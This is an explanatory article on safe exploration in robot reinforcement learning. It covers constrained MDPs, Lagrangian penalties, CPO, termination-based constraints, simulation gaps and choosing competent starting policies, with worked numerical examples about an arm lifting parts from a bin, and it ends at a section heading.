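# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning: early training, late training and deployment

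## Why trial-and-error learning is dangerous on a real robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program gives the result a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. Roboticists use it for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking over rough ground or picking loose parts out of a box. The method depends on exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently seem best in order to learn from the results. A bad try loses points in a video game, but it can make a real robot bend its gripper or hit somebody. Researchers in safe exploration study how a robot can learn this way without crossing limits that people have stated in advance. Crossing one of those limits, for instance by falling or exceeding a contact force threshold, is a safety violation.

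### How the learning works

Take an arm that has to learn to lift a metal part out of a bin. Ten times a second a computer reads the state: the joint angles, the force at the wrist and a camera image of the bin. It then sends out an action, here a target position for the gripper and a command to open or close it. The function that maps the state to the action is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A program gives a reward of 1 when the part clears the rim of the bin and 0 at every other step. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

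$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a lift at step 50 is worth about 0.36 and a lift at step 30 about 0.55. So the objective pays for speed, although nobody wrote speed into the reward.

Almost every step in this task gives no reward, so the algorithm needs a way to tell good gripper positions from bad ones long before the lift. It uses a critic, Q(s, a), which is a learned estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Raffin (2025), in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, explains how the common algorithms train the critic. They take a step the robot has made and move Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward received and γQ(s′, a′) is the critic's discounted estimate for the next step.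 The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q. Where data are thin, the critic's estimate can be far too high, and the policy tends to drift towards the overestimated actions. This is a safety concern because it pulls the arm towards the actions it has tried least.

The robot also explores by deliberately adding noise to its actions. Usually, the action is a = π(s) + ε, where π is the policy, s is the state and ε is drawn anew at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the policy holds the gripper 10 mm above the floor of the bin and σ is 5 mm. A downward draw of more than two standard deviations then puts the target position below the floor. This happens on about 2.3% of draws, or once every 4.4 seconds on average at ten commands a second.

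The algorithm doesn't need this noise when it learns from recorded data, a fixed file of earlier attempts by people or robots. The arm stands still during such training and breaks nothing, but the file holds no evidence about untried actions. Online learning updates the policy from data that the robot is collecting at the time, so the policy can improve on the recorded attempts, but the robot physically carries out the policy's mistakes. Many systems do both. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), for example, trains a manipulation policy on recorded data first and then fine-tunes it online. During fine-tuning, a learned model predicts trouble a few steps ahead, and a separate recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

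The policy for the bin could be a small network that does only this job, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. Engineers used to design the boundary between high-level planning and low-level control by hand. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) says that a VLA could replace this boundary with representations learned in training, but leaves open whether those representations can be made robust. It also notes that most effort on such models still goes into the initial training on broad data, and that the later specialising stage, which uses reinforcement learning, is much less developed than it is for language models.

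### What can go wrong physically

Sinha and colleagues describe the traditional view of physical safety in robotics as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. Their examples are collisions, dropped objects, falls and excessive force on a human partner. The arm at the bin can cause most of these. It can ram the bin wall, crush the part, drop it on something fragile, or swing out over the rim while a technician is reaching in. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning*, Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021) attribute the danger to random exploration, because Gaussian noise is added without regard to constraints, and violating a constraint on a real robot often means a major system failure.

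The typical accident for a legged robot is a fall, and learning can involve a great many of them. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports 9,634 ± 2,647 falls during training, with a recovery controller whose catch rate was 97%. Those falls happened in simulation, where they did no damage. No laboratory could sustain that many on hardware, which helps explain why so few people train a walking robot from scratch in the real world.

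Exploration can also damage a robot through wear, which is easier to overlook. Noise that changes at every step makes a robot shake, and the shaking wears down motors and gears even if the robot never touches anything. Raffin had this problem at the German Aerospace Center while training a humanoid robot's elastic neck, which four tendons pull into position. The set-up kept each tendon's force between 10 and 40 newtons, but this did not limit how often the robot reversed direction. Ordinary step-by-step noise still damaged the tendons through friction on the bearings, and he had to stop the run early.

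Some violations also become unavoidable before any sensor detects them. A gripper that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 5 cm from the bin wall, a collision is certain, although the force sensor still reads zero. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state "supercritical" when no policy that starts there can guarantee to avoid damage. Their test case was a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel earns more reward but increases a humming that can wreck the machine. If the turbine starts with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, and the fuel is cut as fast as the rules allow, their equations give rewards of 2.77 and 1.47 on the first two steps, both above the optimal policy's average of 1.166. The third reward is −1.15, which is past the damage threshold of −1. Every other sequence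 of actions also crosses the threshold by the third step, yet an algorithm that judges states by their current reward would rate this starting state as excellent.

Most of the algorithms in use are model-free, meaning that they learn values and actions directly, without a model that predicts what an action will do. Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* that a robot that learns this way cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Any method that makes exploration safer therefore has to supply knowledge about the effects of actions from another source.

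### Why a simulator removes only part of the risk

A robot arm can instead train in a simulator, where it can have ten thousand collisions overnight without damaging real equipment. This approach has had considerable success. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions, all after training in simulation. But a simulator only approximates the real world, and a policy can score well in training by exploiting the simulator's errors. For example, a simulated gripper might learn that wedging a part against the wall at a physically impossible angle always works. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

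Some of the mismatch between simulator and robot can be fixed. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates kinematic gaps (wrong joint limits, bad calibration, a different control frequency) from dynamic ones (motor delays, play in the gears, friction, contact, deformation). Careful modelling often reduces the kinematic gaps, but the dynamic ones are harder to remove, and lifting a part out of a bin depends largely on friction and contact. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with dexterous hands, found the same problems in practice. The simulator often supplied the object's exact position, which a real camera cannot. Real motors produced different forces from simulated ones given the same commands. The simulator also modelled contact using rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, which left out much of how materials press, slip and deform.

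Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators hardly model part wear, temperature, or the drop in battery voltage under load, and that they usually represent people as simple agents with predefined motions. A technician who reaches into the bin at the wrong moment is therefore modelled worse than almost anything else in the scene, even though the technician's safety matters most.

There is a measurement trap here as well. The standard performance gap is |J_sim − J_real|, the difference between the policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. Imagine that the arm lifts the part in 95% of attempts in both, equally fast. The gap is zero. Yet the real gripper might press on the bin floor with 60 newtons where the simulated one pressed with 15, because the reward never mentioned force. A small performance gap is good news about the task and says little about safety, unless somebody measures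 the safety quantities separately. (Setting a cost limit on them, apart from the reward, is one way of building that into training.)

### How the hazard changes from first trial to service

It helps to divide the work into three periods. Early training covers choosing the policy that online learning starts from and making the first updates from experience on the real robot. Late training is fine-tuning a policy that already does the task, to make it more reliable or faster. Deployment is when the robot does real work, whether or not it keeps learning.

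Early in training, the robot acts erratically and fails often. People expect this, so they run the arm slowly, stand by the stop button and clear the area. Late in training, failures become rare, which is the purpose of the fine-tuning, but two things get worse.

Learning can make a robot faster, because the discounted objective and many reward functions favor reaching the goal sooner. Raffin describes a case in which the designer gives a penalty for every time step and ends the trial as soon as the robot reaches its goal. The policy may learn to arrive as fast as possible and then overshoot at deployment, where nothing ends the trial. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that fails much less often can still release more energy in collisions, in total and especially per collision. As an invented example, suppose the arm's moving mass is 5 kg. Early in training it makes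 60 attempts an hour at 0.25 m/s and 30% end in a collision, which gives 18 collisions at 0.16 joules each, or 2.8 joules an hour. Late in training it makes 240 attempts an hour at 1 m/s and 1% end in a collision, which gives 2.4 collisions at 2.5 joules each, or 6 joules an hour.

The other is the supervisor's attention. A policy that fails once in 1,000 lifts has an 82% chance of completing 200 supervised lifts without a failure. After an afternoon without a failure, most supervisors will look away.

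After deployment, a robot's surroundings change. People who took no part in the training walk past, and bins contain parts that no dataset covered. Sinha and colleagues consider it inevitable that a generalist robot will meet situations its training did not prepare it for. Some of the resulting hazards can occur even when the robot moves smoothly and gently. Their examples include a blanket left on a space heater and peanuts served to someone with an allergy. Physical trials before release are of limited help because they are expensive and dangerous and seldom include the rare events that matter most.

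Gu and colleagues divide the process differently, into three stages: safe exploration, in which the robot gathers information about a new environment without causing harm; safety value alignment, in which it learns from people what they consider safe; and safe collaboration, in which it works with them towards a shared goal. These stages are based on the robot's relation to people, so someone could be standing next to it at any stage, and a deployed robot may return to the first stage whenever its environment changes. Sinha and colleagues organise the life cycle by engineering decisions, from data collection through model design and training to deployment and hardware. Early training, late training and deployment are based on how competent the policy already is, which determines how often and how severely it fails.

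### Where the term comes from

Readers who come from AI safety probably know the term "safe exploration" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it as one of five research problems about accidents. The term is older than that paper. Hans and colleagues used it in a title in 2008, and Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) already referred to "a large number of articles". Moldovan and Abbeel objected that the 2008 approach judged safety by the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate, so it could not prove anything safe.

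Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this literature and called the problem arguably the most studied of those they discussed. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They explained that the usual engineering solution is to hard-code safe behavior, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but a search-and-rescue robot has too many ways to fail for anyone to list.

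Amodei and colleagues collected six remedies, most of which are still used in some form. A designer can change the objective so that it penalises rare disasters or high variance instead of maximising the average, though at the time nobody had tested such methods with deep neural networks. Expert demonstrations can provide a baseline policy, and exploration can stay close to it. Exploration can also move into simulation, though the researchers expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. The robot can explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does bounded or recoverable harm, like a quadcopter high above the ground. If it has a trusted policy and a model of the environment, it can limit itself to actions from which that policy could recover, such as a dive that leaves room to pull out. Finally, the robot can ask a person before doing anything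 risky, though while learning it may take too many exploratory actions, too quickly, for a person to judge.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) still call safe exploration "a fundamental challenge" that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world. Their method directly addresses the objection from 2012. It samples a finite set of possible models of how the robot behaves and accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints in all of them. They tested the method in simulation and on robot hardware, and proved that it is safe throughout learning with high probability, under regularity conditions on the system.

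## Stating the safety limits and building them into training

A method like this needs constraints that somebody has already written down, in quantities the robot can measure. "Don't hurt the technician" is no use to a training algorithm, but "stop if anything breaks the light beam across the rim of the bin" is. For the arm that lifts parts out of a bin, a first list could look like this, with invented thresholds:

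| Hazard | Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician reaches into the bin | Light beam across the rim | Any interruption | Stop the robot |
| A collision bends the gripper | Force at the wrist | 80 N | End the episode |
| Repeated knocks loosen the gripper | Force at the wrist | 40 N (a "hard contact") | Add a cost of 1 |
| A motor overheats | Motor temperature | Not yet known | Log only |

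The right response to a crossed limit depends on what can still go wrong afterwards. If a technician's hand is in the bin, there is no time for the policy to improve, so the arm has to stop regardless of what the policy commands. After an 80 N collision, the gripper may be jammed, and the risk of continuing the attempt outweighs what the policy could learn from it. A single 40 N knock does little harm, so training can simply aim to keep such knocks rare. Nobody knows yet which motor temperatures matter, so the system only logs them, and a few weeks of records should show where to set a threshold.

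A single sensor reading is often a poor signal that a robot has broken a safety limit. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon, and most of their work on limits went into defining them. They count a foot as stumbling when the horizontal force on it exceeds a set multiple of the vertical force, and as slipping when it moves sideways while carrying load, which excludes a foot swinging through the air. The motors can briefly deliver more than their normal operating torque, but the torque limits are set at the normal values because sustained overload produces heat and shortens the motors' life.

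The force sensor reacts too late in the braking example above, so the bin needs a combined signal too. A better signal compares the arm's distance to the wall with its stopping distance, v²/2a, which shrinks to a quarter when the arm halves its speed.

Researchers who test algorithms in simulation can skip most of this work. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, for instance, the cost records touching hazards, leaving safe regions or exceeding a velocity limit, and the simulator detects each of these events exactly when it happens. A real robot has to detect them with sensors, which sometimes miss them.

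### A limit on the average

The standard way to build a limit into training is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps a safety cost separate from the reward and puts a ceiling on it:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d,$$

where c_t is the safety cost at step t and d is the cost limit. If each hard contact costs 1 and the cost isn't discounted, d = 0.05 allows an average of one hard contact in 20 attempts.

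If reward and harm are combined in a single score, a large enough reward can always make up for some harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason for keeping the two separate. Separating them also lets an engineer state a limit in newtons or metres per second instead of guessing how many points to deduct per newton. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for several legged robots this way and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

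Discounting can loosen the limit without anybody noticing. If the algorithm discounts cost at γ = 0.98, a hard contact at step 50 counts as only 0.36 of a contact. A policy whose contacts all happen around step 50 could average 0.137 hard contacts per episode, nearly three times the intended number, and still meet the discounted limit.

A limit on the average also doesn't restrict how hard contacts are spread across episodes. A limit of 0.05 hard contacts per episode allows one contact in every 20 episodes, or ten in a single episode out of 200.

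### A limit in every state

A stricter limit requires k(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 at every step t, where k could be the wrist force minus 40 N. Few noisy systems can meet this limit with certainty, so a common version requires the whole episode to stay within it with probability at least 1 − α.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how a limit on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode relates to a limit on the average number of unsafe steps, counted without discounting. If the expected number per episode is at most α, then the probability of any unsafe step is also at most α, because an episode with a violation contains at least one such step. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in 4% of episodes and stays there for 100 steps would keep 96% of episodes safe, which is enough for α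 = 0.05, but it would average 4 unsafe steps per episode, 80 times the limit on the average.

The whole-episode version is harder to learn from. When Mestres and colleagues trained on it directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is a single yes or no per episode. They switched to a cost at each step that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

Training on safe examples doesn't keep a model within limits in every state either. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers set position limits at the extreme values found in the demonstrations, so every demonstration lay inside them, and then fine-tuned the model on those demonstrations. Under familiar test conditions, the model stayed within the limits on 83.6% of steps when lifting a pot and 20.4% when placing a shoe. A second model stayed within them on 15.1%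 and 5.9% of steps. The limits were tight and a tiny overshoot counted as much as a large one, so a step outside them wasn't necessarily dangerous. The results show that a model trained to imitate safe data can still leave the range of that data most of the time.

### When the limit starts to apply

Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* distinguishes safe exploration, in which the robot stays within the safety limits throughout training, from safe policy learning, in which only the final policy has to. Safe exploration makes it possible to train on a real robot, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge: the constraints, how the robot moves, or a backup policy. Safe policy learning requires less prior knowledge and applies to more tasks, but it allows any number of violations during training.

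Liu pairs safe exploration with limits in every state and safe policy learning with limits on the average. Other pairings are possible. For example, Wendl and colleagues limit the average but require J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy of every training episode n. Readers told that a method "satisfies the constraints" therefore need to know which kind of limit it satisfies and from which episode.

### Putting a price on cost

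The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It trains the policy to maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

where the price λ is never negative. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost Ĵ_c with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\right),$$

with a step size η. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". Adding this price to PPO, a popular algorithm that keeps each policy update small, gives PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in this field.

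Suppose the limit at the bin is 0.05 hard contacts per episode. Suppose also that the arm has learned to drag the part up along the wall, which causes 0.20 hard contacts per episode and earns 0.3 more reward than a policy that just meets the limit. With a penalty of λ per hard contact, dragging has a net advantage of 0.3 − 0.15λ, so it scores lower than the policy that meets the limit only when λ exceeds 2.

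The penalty starts at 0, η is 1, and an update follows every 100 episodes. Each update raises the penalty by the excess, 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The policy still scores higher by taking the shortcut after 13 updates, when the penalty is 1.95, but not after 14, when it is 2.10. By then the arm has run 1,400 episodes and made about 280 hard contacts, where the limit would have allowed 70. If the policy now settles at the limit, the excess is zero and the penalty stays at 2.10. An engineer who tests only this final policy will correctly report that it meets the limit, but the test will not count the hard contacts made during training.

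Raising the penalty λ faster can correct the policy after fewer contacts, but λ can also overshoot. With η = 10, λ reaches 3 after two updates and about 40 contacts. A neural network doesn't change its behavior as soon as that behavior stops scoring best, though. Suppose the change takes six updates, by which time λ is 9. Suppose also that an arm that never enters the bin earns 0.4 less reward than the policy at the limit. Because it makes no contacts, the formula credits it with 0.05λ, so once λ exceeds 8 the arm scores best by staying out of the bin. The penalty then falls by 0.5 per update until reaching into the bin scores better again.

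Such swings are a familiar problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty weight that adjusts late and alternates between too low, which leads to violations, and too high, which leads to overly cautious policies. In the simulated comparisons of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. Chance adds to the swings. A policy with a true rate of exactly 0.05 hard contacts per episode averages five per 100 episodes, but two or nine would be unremarkable, and either would change the penalty weight.

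Control engineers have long dealt with similar overshoot, and some of their fixes carry over. According to the textbook, the plain update reacts only to accumulated error, and adding terms for the current error and its rate of change reduces the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by using a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports results from simulation and leaves real robots to future work.

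Penalty weights are harder to set when a safety limit applies in every state, because each state then needs its own weight, or multiplier, which a second network has to learn. The paper on multiplier networks warns that such a network can wrongly raise the multiplier in safe areas next to a hazard. It proposes an extra quadratic penalty to stabilize training, which it describes as a previously unsolved problem.

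A fixed penalty weight would avoid the oscillation. Any weight between 2 and 8 would make the policy at the limit score best of the three behaviours at the bin, but nobody would know that range before training, so somebody would have to guess. Mestres and colleagues found the same problem when they taught a simulated humanoid to squat. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as their own method if the weight was right, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

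### Keeping each update within the limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It runs the current policy and uses the data to estimate how changing the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that have a predicted cost of at most d and act much like the current policy. The second condition defines a "trust region", which is needed because data from the current policy reveal little about a policy that behaves very differently.

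*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises the benefit as a bound on the worst violation at each update, which is weaker than a guarantee of no violations. According to the original *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the strict update is always feasible only if the starting policy already meets the limit, so an arm that starts with the shortcut at the bin has no such assurance. The strict update also takes steps too small for practical use, so the working algorithm only approximates it.

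Mestres and colleagues use a related algorithm, which updates the policy as closely as it can to the direction that would best increase reward alone, without pushing the cost over the limit. They prove that a policy that starts within the limit stays within it, or within a margin of it, with high probability throughout training. The margin depends on the bias in the estimates and shrinks as each update uses more episodes. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer episodes than the proof requires.

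### Ending the episode as a penalty

Ending an episode early penalises the policy even without an explicit penalty, because the robot loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the attempt. Suppose the arm hits the wall 20 steps before it would have lifted the part, which earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.98. The collision forfeits an expected reward of about 0.60 (0.9 × 0.98²⁰) if the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, but only about 0.07 if it succeeds in 10%. The deterrent is therefore weakest early in training, when collisions are most frequent, and a collision after the last reward isn't penalised at all.

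*KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of training on its own hardware, reports that safety stops became rarer over a run of late-phase fine-tuning. The arm halts and the episode ends when the force at the wrist exceeds a threshold. The policies had first learned from demonstrations and already succeeded in most attempts on some tasks, so ending an episode early lost them a lot of expected reward.

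With many limits, ending the episode at every crossing can prevent learning altogether. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 in simulation with more than 60 limit terms, covering torque, joint speed, contact force and walking style. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward at all. Their alternative, constraints as terminations, makes the end a matter of probability:

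$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, c_i^max is a running estimate of the largest recent excess, and p_i^max is the highest termination probability for that limit. The simulated robot keeps moving, but training multiplies the reward at this step and all later ones by 1 − δ. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 2 N·m, c_i^max is 8 N·m and p_i^max is 0.25, then δ is 0.0625. Ten such steps in a row reduce later rewards to about 52% of what they would otherwise be.

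Chane-Sane and colleagues set p^max to 1 for knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for everything else. In simulation on flat ground, the resulting policy averaged a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for an earlier constrained method. The researchers then ran policies trained with the method on a real Solo-12, which climbed stairs, a slope and a high platform.

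Graded termination still allows violations. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, who used the same technique, explain that the best policy will violate a limit slightly whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. Their lunar robot spent up to ten times less time beyond its soft limits than one trained without constraints, and never crossed a hard limit in their evaluation.

### Violations during training and at the end

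Mestres and colleagues tracked the share of training episodes with at least one violation, which is the right measure for this question. Their simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1, had to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 m, and crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m. Unlike plain PPO, their method learned both tasks while respecting the limits. On squatting, CPO was less safe and earned less reward than their method, while PPO-Lagrangian earned similar reward but was less safe. They ran only finished policies on the real humanoid, so its performance is evidence about the end of training and not the earlier stages.

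Wendl and colleagues compared methods on five simulated tasks where the starting policy had learned under slightly wrong physics, and recorded the highest cost each method reached at any point in training. Only their own method, SOOPER, stayed within the limit on all five tasks. The methods that exceeded it on at least one task included a Lagrangian-type method, which they chose because practitioners would typically use it for this kind of fine-tuning.

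SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which took 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy. SOOPER enforces the limit by switching to a cautious backup policy when the predicted total cost reaches it, so the result supports having a fallback more than it supports penalising cost. The limit applied to the expected total cost, so staying within it does not mean that the car never touched a tyre.

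Liu reports another training run on a real robot, an arm that plays air hockey. The policy scored in 86% of attempts in simulation and 12% when first moved to the real table. After 3,000 episodes on the real table, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. The safety limits kept the mallet on the table, the elbow and wrist clear of it, and the joints within their range. Liu's method, ATACOM, converts every action the policy picks, including random ones, into a motion that stays within the limits. It needs a full model of how the robot moves, and someone has to verify the limits for each new task.

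Both of these hardware runs relied on either a backup policy or a model of the robot, and a penalty or a termination rule provides neither. The runs are therefore not evidence that a Lagrangian method could have done the same from scratch.

### How limits go wrong

Some safety limits don't cover the actual hazard. The lunar robot's training limited torque and speed in the leg joints but not in the arm joints, and a hard limit forbade the arm to touch anything. This was reasonable because the arm moved through free space, but Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that work involving contact would also need limits on the arm's forces and torques. Someone who reused their list for picking up rocks would have to drop the ban on contact, and nothing in the training would then limit how hard the arm pressed. At the bin, a 41 N contact and a 400 N contact each add one to the count of hard contacts,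 so a policy could halve the count and do more damage. The formula for δ takes the maximum over all limits, so a robot that is already far over its torque limit gets no extra penalty for a smaller excess in speed.

Other limits are so severe that the robot stops attempting the task or never learns it. The zero reward in the Solo-12 experiment is the clearest case. Mestres and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to avoid obstacles, and found that raising the safety penalties in plain PPO made training unstable. The usual remedy is to start with loose limits and tighten them. Mestres and colleagues lowered the ceiling for crawling from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raised the maximum termination probability from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to avoid overly cautious behaviour early on. This approach makes sense in a simulator, but on a real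 robot it would apply the loosest limits when the policy is least skilled.

Rewards can also favor risky behavior, in which case further training doesn't make the policy safer. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a version of ATACOM with an ordinary unconstrained algorithm. On some tasks, the highest-scoring policy was also safe. On a quadrotor task and one form of air hockey, the unconstrained policy was still breaking limits at the end of training, and scored higher because of it.

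Combining termination with negative rewards can teach a robot to violate a limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found that (1 − δ) shrinks penalties along with rewards. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 per step for its task and loses 0.5 for using too much power, a net −0.3. If it crosses a hard limit, δ becomes 1 and every later reward becomes 0, which is better than −0.3. They replaced each penalty with a positive reward for the desired behaviour, such as exp(−P/μ) for low power P, where μ sets the scale. No step can then score below zero, so a violation can never raise the total. The arm at the bin would have the same problem if it lost points for every failed grasp and its episodes ended at 80 N. A policy that expects more failed grasps than lifts would then score better by ramming the wall.

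## Early phase: choosing a policy that is already competent

Most current systems begin online learning with a policy that can already do some of the task. One reason is that an arm that already lifts the part in most attempts has little to gain from hitting the wall, and it collides less often while it learns. The other is that it gets its first reward sooner. Suppose random motion lifts the part once in 10,000 attempts. At 60 attempts an hour, the first reward takes about a week of continuous running, and if 30% of attempts end in a collision, the arm collides about 3,000 times in that week. A policy that succeeds in half its attempts gets its first reward within a few minutes.

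*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on real robots and expects learning from scratch on hardware to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". For vision-language-action models (VLAs), cost alone is nearly enough reason to avoid training from scratch. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) expects most practitioners to fine-tune a pre-trained model on expert demonstrations. According to Stanford's 2026 lecture *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, the success rate of models trained this way often levels off at around 80%, while a robot that works alone often needs more than 99%. Reinforcement learning is meant to close that gap, using the imitation-trained model as its starting policy.

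### Imitating demonstrations

The most direct way to get a starting policy is to have a person steer the robot through the task and train a network to reproduce the recorded actions. Training minimises the average squared difference between the policy's action and the person's,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2,$$

over the N recorded pairs of state and action. *TACTFUL* (2026) uses this loss for a robot that finds and identifies objects by touch alone. The robot starts from 5,311 demonstrations because random exploration could cause unsafe contacts, and no simulator reproduces touch well enough to train in.

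The loss is computed only on states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose that at each step the policy has a 1% chance of an error that moves the gripper to a position outside the demonstrations. Over 50 steps, 39% of attempts will include at least one such error. The data contains no examples of what to do from there, so the policy's next action may move the gripper even further from the demonstrated states.

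One common remedy is to add noisy copies of the recorded states to the training data. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this, but notes that the copies contain no recovery actions because each keeps the action recorded for the original state. If the demonstrator moved the gripper straight down, a copy displaced 2 cm towards the bin wall is also labelled "down". The policy then learns to continue down beside the wall instead of moving back to the middle.

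Selecting demonstrations carefully doesn't solve this either. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VLAs on simulated household tasks using only demonstrations that an automatic monitor had passed as successful and safe. The policies still broke a safety rule in 21–42% of the attempts in which they engaged with an object, and adding more such demonstrations didn't eliminate these violations.

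Their figures also show how an incompetent policy can appear safe. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged with an object in only 41% of attempts and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all attempts. After fine-tuning, it engaged in 84% of attempts and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all attempts. The overall rate fell only slightly because the model, though much safer when handling objects, handled them twice as often. A comparison of starting policies should therefore report violations both as a share of all attempts and as a share of attempts in which the policy engaged with an object.

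### Training in simulation with varied physics

A simulated arm can crash without damaging anything, so its training can include the mistakes and recoveries that demonstrations usually lack. Engineers use domain randomisation, which varies friction, masses, delays and other properties at random between episodes, to keep the policy from relying on one imperfect model of the physics.

The range of variation in training has to include the real robot and its surroundings. Suppose two fingers hold a 5-newton part by friction. Each finger must press with at least 5/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. If training varies μ between 0.5 and 1.0, a policy that always presses with 6 newtons never drops the part. But an oily part with μ = 0.3 needs 8.3 newtons, so the same policy drops it. Extending the range down to 0.2 would teach the arm to press with 12.5 newtons, which might crush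 a fragile part. A wider range prepares the policy for more conditions, but it can make the policy rougher or slower than the real task requires.

As and colleagues point out that training the starting policy in simulation works especially well for walking, where simulators are more accurate, but that simulators often handle contact-rich tasks and complex camera scenes poorly. When tuning their own simulated training, they ran 8,192 copies of a four-legged Unitree Go1 in parallel, and 512 copies of a Franka arm that had to find and lift a cube using camera images. A policy trained in simulation also comes with a critic that learned the simulator's physics. On the real robot, that critic can overestimate the value of actions, and the first online updates may then damage a good starting policy.

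Simulation can also reduce the number of real demonstrations a robot needs. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) compared two policies that were fine-tuned on a small set of real demonstrations to move a chess king with a real arm. One policy started from the released π0.5, and the other from a version already trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. With 128 real demonstrations, the first succeeded in 2 of 25 trials and the second in 18. With 32, the first never gripped the king, while the second succeeded 7 times.

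*Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) found a similar benefit on five real tasks, including hanging mugs and stacking cups, with one to two hours of demonstrations per task. The policy with simulated pre-training reached nearly every stage of the tasks more often than one trained on the real demonstrations alone. Both studies used only imitation, so they compare the competence of policies before any reinforcement learning. Both graded trials by task progress, so a robot could score well while knocking things over.

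### Learning from recorded data

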